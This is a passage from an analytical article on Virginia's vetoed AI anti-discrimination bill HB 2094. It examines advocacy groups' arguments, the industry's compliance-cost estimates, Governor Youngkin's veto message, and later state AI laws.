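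EPIC and the Consumer Federation wanted an outright ban on discriminatory AI. EPIC complained that the act treated algorithmic discrimination as less harmful than other kinds because it imposed only a duty of care. The objection was partly about the law's form, since other laws already prohibited the same discrimination. But a ban would have let the Attorney General penalize discrimination under the act even when a company had taken reasonable care.

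Two of EPIC's other claims were overstated. It said companies could avoid liability for discrimination by completing the required documents, but the presumption applied only to the act's own duty of care, and the Attorney General could rebut it. EPIC also said the bill restricted people's right to sue, but the bill expressly preserved existing rights to sue, though it created no new one. The request for a private right to sue still deserved serious consideration, because the Attorney General would have had few staff to enforce the act.

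Andrews noted resistance from civil interest groups that often support bills of this kind. Workers had the most to lose from the employment exclusion, but no labor union or civil rights organization signed the letter to senators. These organizations may have lobbied without publishing a position, so their absence is weak evidence of what they thought of the bill.

### The Transparency Coalition's defense

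The Transparency Coalition defended the final text. In *Victory in Virginia*, Jaisimha said it balanced the security of individuals with the "assurance and clarity" that technology companies need. He described the problem as the growing use of AI in "fully-automated life-altering decisions", which is close to what the act would have covered. The article also emphasized that developers would have to disclose their systems' known limitations, foreseeable discrimination risks and evaluation results.

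The article quoted Tatiana Rice of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, on the bill's limits. She called the framework "notably narrower in scope" than Colorado's and noted that companies would not have to report to the Attorney General or make public disclosures. The enrolled bill did require deployers to make available a summary of how they managed discrimination risks, without specifying to whom. The coalition also wrote that the Attorney General would have to issue a formal demand for information before enforcing the act, but the bill made such a demand optional.

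Jaisimha said that the coalition would keep working with Maldonado in the next session, which suggests that it saw the act as a first step. A good argument for that approach was that the act preserved existing claims and legislators could have widened it later. EPIC and the Consumer Federation, however, expected a weak law to encourage noncompliance, and EPIC urged other states not to copy its loopholes. They had some reason to doubt that later changes would favor consumers, since most of the changes made to the bill between 27 January and 12 February had favored companies.

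## The campaign for a veto, the governor's decision and what followed

Governor Youngkin had taken no public position on HB 2094 when it reached him, and his office did not answer Andrews's request for comment. Business associations and free-market groups spent the next month asking him to veto it. They repeated their January argument that existing law was enough and made new ones about small firms, federal policy, Europe and the state's economy.

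### New arguments in the letters

The best-founded of these complaints was that the bill did not exempt small businesses. In its letter of 19 February, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) pointed out that Virginia's consumer privacy law has such a limit. That law applies only to businesses that handle many people's data, whereas HB 2094 applied to a business of any size that used a high-risk system. Colorado's law also excused some small businesses from impact assessments and risk-management policies, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon. In October, Maldonado had promised some protection for small firms, but the amendments later removed the clause that came closest to providing it. An exemption would have had a drawback, though, because a small landlord's software can harm a wrongly rejected tenant as much as a large landlord's can.

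The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also said HB 2094 "fails to harmonize" with the Virginia Human Rights Act, the state's main discrimination law, but did not describe a conflict. It is hard to see one, because the enrolled bill covered only discrimination that was already unlawful and left existing legal claims intact.

A day later, the R Street Institute's *Letter to Virginia Governor Glenn Youngkin in Opposition to VA HB 2094* (2025) appealed to federal policy. Adam Thierer, who had testified against the bill in January, and his colleague Robert Melvin wrote the letter and copied in three senior members of Youngkin's staff. They told Youngkin that the bill ran counter to President Trump's executive order of 23 January, which called for removing barriers to American leadership in AI. They also quoted Vice President JD Vance's speech in Paris on 11 February, which warned that excessive regulation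 could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Maldonado had filed the bill before either event. The order directed federal agencies and did not stop states from passing their own laws, so the appeal gave Youngkin, a Republican, a reason to side with his party's administration but not a legal objection to the bill.

The R Street Institute again compared the bill with European regulation, as did NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies. Like the EU's AI Act, HB 2094 put heavier duties on AI in sensitive uses. But unlike the EU act, it did not ban any uses outright, make developers certify high-risk systems before selling them, or allow fines of millions of euros. Thierer and Melvin added that the EU had just abandoned its AI Liability Directive. That proposal would have made it easier for people to sue over harm caused by AI, whereas HB 2094 gave nobody a new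 right to sue. Their warning about "frivolous litigation" has the same weakness, since only the Attorney General could have enforced the act.

ALEC Action (2025) claimed on 28 February that the bill's definitions threatened to cover "nearly all modern computing software" that uses machine learning or algorithms. The group is the advocacy arm of the American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model bills for conservative state legislators. The bill's text does not support the claim, since it covered only systems intended for the listed decisions and excluded many common technologies by name. Consumer groups complained that the definitions covered too little, which is the better reading of the text.

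ALEC Action was more persuasive on competition. It borrowed the term "Little Tech" from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and argued that large companies can afford compliance work that would put a new rival out of business. HB 2094 would have given a three-person startup selling tenant-screening software the same documentation duties as a large company. How much that would have mattered depends on what the documents would have cost, and the letter gave no figure.

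As an alternative, ALEC Action offered its own model law, based on Utah's. Under it, a state "learning laboratory" studies AI policy and signs agreements that relax particular rules for a company while it tests a product under supervision. If the test goes well, the state can relax the rules more widely. These tests could show legislators which rules hinder useful products, but they would do little for people rejected by existing hiring or lending systems.

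### Would AI companies have left?

Adam Kovacevich, the founder of the industry group Chamber of Progress, warned in an opinion piece for the Virginia news site Cardinal News that HB 2094 could turn the state "from an AI hub into a ghost town". He put Virginia's AI sector at $1.71 billion and its technology workforce at 330,000, and noted that federal layoffs had just hit many Virginia families. In January, the Virginia Institute for Public Policy had named Indiana, Tennessee and Minnesota as states competing for AI investment.

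However, the bill gave companies little reason to move, because it applied to businesses operating in Virginia wherever they had their offices. A developer that moved from Richmond to Nashville would still have had to comply if it kept selling hiring software to Virginia employers. Avoiding the law would have meant giving up its Virginia customers, probably a larger sacrifice than moving. A company might still have seen the law as a sign of stricter regulation to come and invested elsewhere, but Kovacevich gave no example of one planning to do so.

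Kovacevich also predicted that courts would probably dismantle the law, but he did not say on what grounds. He pointed to Colorado, where Governor Jared Polis had signed the 2024 law with misgivings and legislators were already considering changes. His account of Colorado was accurate, but the state's law had not yet taken effect, so it could not show whether such a law drives companies away.

### The $290 million estimate

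Kovacevich also wrote that complying with HB 2094 could cost Virginia's "AI stakeholders" $290 million, with further costs at each model update. CIO Dive, a trade publication, dates the Chamber of Progress analysis behind this figure to February 2025. A search did not turn up the analysis. On 27 February, however, the Chamber of Progress sent Maryland's Senate *Please oppose SB 936 and protect AI innovation in Maryland* (2025), which gives a nearly identical estimate for a similar bill and attaches the method.

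The Maryland calculation multiplies the value of the whole US AI market by Maryland's share of the country's internet searches for AI, then takes 17.22% of the result as the cost of compliance. The percentage comes from a study for the European Commission that estimated how much the EU's AI Act would add to the cost of building an AI model. Virginia's published figures fit the same formula, so the association probably used it for both states. The table shows the calculation, with an added last line that applies the study's assumption that only a tenth of AI systems would be high-risk.

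| Step | Maryland | Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| US AI market, 2025 | $66.2 billion | $66.2 billion (assumed) |
| State's share of AI searches | 2.50% | About 2.6% (implied) |
| State's AI market | $1.66 billion | $1.71 billion |
| Compliance cost at 17.22% | $285 million | $294 million |
| Same, if 10% of systems are high-risk | About $29 million | About $29 million |

The formula's main error is that it applies the full cost of rules for high-risk systems to every kind of AI, including chatbots and image generators. The Brussels think tank CEPS, which co-wrote the European study, had already objected to the same mistake in another paper, which multiplied 17% by all of Europe's AI spending. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) called the result "grossly exaggerated" and explained that the percentage applied only to high-risk systems, and in full only to companies that met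 none of the requirements already. HB 2094 may have covered even less than a tenth of AI systems, because it left out those whose output a person meaningfully considers.

The other inputs are also doubtful. Searches for AI measure residents' curiosity rather than companies' spending. The European study included the cost of rules on training data and human oversight, neither of which the enrolled Virginia bill specifically required. But the formula does not separately count what banks, landlords and employers would have spent on notices, explanations and appeals, which were among the bill's main requirements. So $29 million is not a reliable estimate either, though it is a fairer use of the study.

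The claim about updates exaggerates the cost further. In the Maryland version, the association assumed that a company would pay the full cost again each time it updated any model. CEPS had estimated that a company with no quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and then €71,400 a year to maintain it, and that the system would reduce the cost of making later products comply. HB 2094 required a new impact assessment only after a significant update.

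A smaller figure began to circulate after the veto. Ogletree Deakins wrote that "industry analysts" had put the cost to AI developers at "nearly $30 million". The law firm Jackson Lewis gave the same amount, without a source, in the National Law Review's *Virginia's Governor Vetos AI Bill* (2025). It appears there between two sentences describing Youngkin's veto message, so a reader would assume it was the governor's number, but the message contains no cost estimate. Someone may have applied the one-in-ten assumption to the Chamber of Progress estimate of $290 million, or simply dropped a zero, since either would produce $29 million.

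The campaign's only other cost estimate came from the Virginia Institute for Public Policy, which put the cost at $10,000 to $500,000 a year for a small business and possibly more than $10 million for a large one. The two estimates can't be reconciled because nobody had counted the businesses that the act would cover. A total of $290 million would pay for 29 large companies at $10 million each, or for 580 to 29,000 small ones. The European figures suggest that a small developer starting from scratch could have faced costs in the hundreds of thousands of dollars under rules as strict as the EU's. Virginia's rules were looser, and a shop or landlord using someone else's software would have had different and probably cheaper work.

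### A supporter's reply

Renee Ding, who manages a fund that supports Democratic candidates, defended the bill in a piece that Cardinal News (2025) published on 24 March, the day of the veto. She was responding to an opinion piece from the previous Wednesday, evidently Kovacevich's. Ding said that the bill was narrow, that its drafters had consulted industry thoroughly, and that it would hold companies to account without restricting innovation. She wrote that the industry's figures "border on fraud".

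Ding was right to distrust the figures, but she did not identify what was wrong with them, and the accusation of near-fraud goes too far. The Chamber of Progress used a bad method, but it had published that method in Maryland. Ding described the bill's scope more accurately than its opponents did when she said that it covered systems making decisions "with no human input". Her examples, release from jail and legal marriage status, were poor. Both were on the bill's list of consequential decisions, but governments normally make those decisions, and the bill did not regulate governments. Hiring, lending or housing would have been better examples.

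Ding also said that Colorado had set a "strong precedent" for balancing progress and safety. Colorado's law had no results yet, which was a problem for both this claim and Kovacevich's argument about Colorado.

### The veto message

Youngkin vetoed the bill on 24 March, his last day to act on it. His veto statement, *Governor's Veto* (Governor of Virginia, 2025), is six short paragraphs long and does not discuss any specific provision of the bill. Several of its reasons had already appeared in the letters.

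Youngkin began with his own record on AI. His Executive Order 30 of 2024, which ALEC Action had praised in its letter, set standards for the state government's use of AI and created a task force of industry experts. The order was not a substitute for HB 2094, which would have regulated private businesses and excluded governments. Companies that sell AI to state agencies must meet the order's standards, as Ogletree Deakins noted, but a private bank or landlord has no duties under it.

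Turning to the economy, Youngkin wrote that his administration had met its goal of helping to launch 10,000 startups and had added thousands of technology jobs. He said HB 2094 would undermine this, "stifling the AI industry as it is taking off", but did not estimate how many jobs or how much investment the state would lose. Kovacevich and the R Street Institute had both warned of economic damage. Youngkin's wording is close to the line from Vance that Thierer and Melvin had quoted, but the expression is common, and he may have taken it from their letter, from the speech or from neither.

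Youngkin's next reason was that existing laws already protect consumers, an argument made in every major letter against the bill. He listed laws on discrimination, privacy, data use and libel. HB 2094 had nothing to do with libel, but another of Maldonado's bills, HB 2124, did. The Transparency Coalition's *Virginia Gov. Youngkin signs one AI bill, vetoes another* (2025) reported that Youngkin signed HB 2124 the same day he vetoed HB 2094. HB 2124 extends defamation law to AI-generated content and makes it a crime to use such content for fraud. The two decisions are consistent with business groups' recommendation to extend existing laws where they fell short rather than build a separate system for AI.

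He also called the bill's framework too rigid for a fast-changing industry. This is only partly fair, because companies could have met many of the requirements by following outside standards, such as the federal NIST framework, and the bodies that write them can revise them without new legislation. But legislators would have had to amend the law to change the definitions of which systems were covered.

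Youngkin's concern for "smaller firms and startups that lack large legal compliance departments" had the most support in the bill's text. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, ALEC Action and the R Street Institute had all raised it. It was also the easiest problem to fix. Andrews pointed out in *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill* that Youngkin could have returned the bill with amendments. One amendment could have exempted small businesses, as Colorado did. He did not explain why he chose a veto. His closing argument, that government should enable innovators and not burden them, suggests that he objected to the bill's whole approach and that an exemption would not have satisfied him.

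Youngkin did not mention the Trump administration, the EU, China, lawsuits or the $290 million, all of which lobbyists had raised. He also did not repeat the consumer groups' complaint that the bill was too weak. His reasons overlapped with those in the letters, but that does not show that the letters persuaded him. ALEC Action, at least, was appealing to views it thought he already held when it asked him to continue his "consistent and principled regulatory approach".

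### Reactions from both sides

Maldonado said she was disappointed, and that the bill "would have ensured that artificial intelligence could not be used to discriminate" in housing, health care, education and other areas. That overstates its effect, since the act would have required reasonable care, not guaranteed a result. She had apparently expected the veto. Pluribus News' *Youngkin AI veto signals growing anti-regulation push* reported that in a radio interview the week before, she said she was ready to bring the bill back the next year, and compared AI with social media, which she thought lawmakers had left alone for too long. She was willing to keep revising the act before it took effect in 2026 if Youngkin signed it.

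The consumer groups that had found the bill too weak did not regret the veto. In *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025), EPIC law fellow Kara Williams said the organization was "pleased to see it vetoed" and urged other states not to repeat Virginia's mistakes. Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports told Pluribus News that legislators who wanted to protect their constituents "should be setting their sights higher". Both groups hoped a stronger bill could pass later. That looked unlikely in March 2025, when even a bill they considered nearly meaningless had passed the Senate by two votes and been vetoed.

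The Transparency Coalition, which had supported the bill to the end, hoped legislators would take it up again. The coalition blamed a wider push by technology companies and venture capital firms against state regulation, and singled out Andreessen Horowitz as an aggressive lobbyist. It did not report any lobbying by the firm on HB 2094, although ALEC Action had used the firm's argument.

Opponents of the bill welcomed the veto. Brianna January of the Chamber of Progress told CIO Dive that the growth of technologies like AI was "key to the Commonwealth's economic future". Thierer responded by warning about the number of AI bills in other states, which the legislative tracker MultiState put at around 921 so far that year. The Virginia branch of Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, also welcomed the veto in *AFP-VA Applauds Gov. Youngkin's Signatures, Vetoes on Key Legislation*.

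Pluribus News described the veto as part of a Republican turn against laws like Colorado's. Earlier in March, Texas Representative Giovanni Capriglione had replaced a similar bill with one that dealt mainly with the state government's own use of AI. Matthew Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, disagreed that the mood had changed. He said nobody had expected strong AI laws from Republican states that year, and that bills he considered strong were still pending in California, Massachusetts and New York.

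### The veto stands

The veto stood when the General Assembly reconvened on 2 April. An override required a two-thirds vote in each chamber, which at full attendance meant 67 delegates and 27 senators. HB 2094 had passed with the votes of 52 delegates and 21 senators. Even if all of them had voted to override, Democrats would have needed 15 more Republican delegates and six Republican senators, and only one Republican had voted for the final text.

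Abigail Spanberger, a Democrat, succeeded Youngkin in January 2026. The threat of a Republican veto was gone, but legislators still put off most of that year's AI bills until 2027. Before they take those bills up again, they will have an October 2026 report from the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), the General Assembly's audit body.

On 14 May 2026, Colorado repealed the 2024 act that Maldonado had used as a model and replaced it with a reduced version, according to *Connecticut Enacts AI Framework While Colorado Scales Back Landmark AI Law* (2026). Kovacevich had been right that Colorado might retreat, but the original law had not yet taken effect, so its repeal is not evidence either way on whether it would have driven companies away. Two weeks later Connecticut, whose earlier bill had also influenced the 2025 proposals, enacted a law with narrower requirements for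 automated decisions, chatbots and synthetic media.
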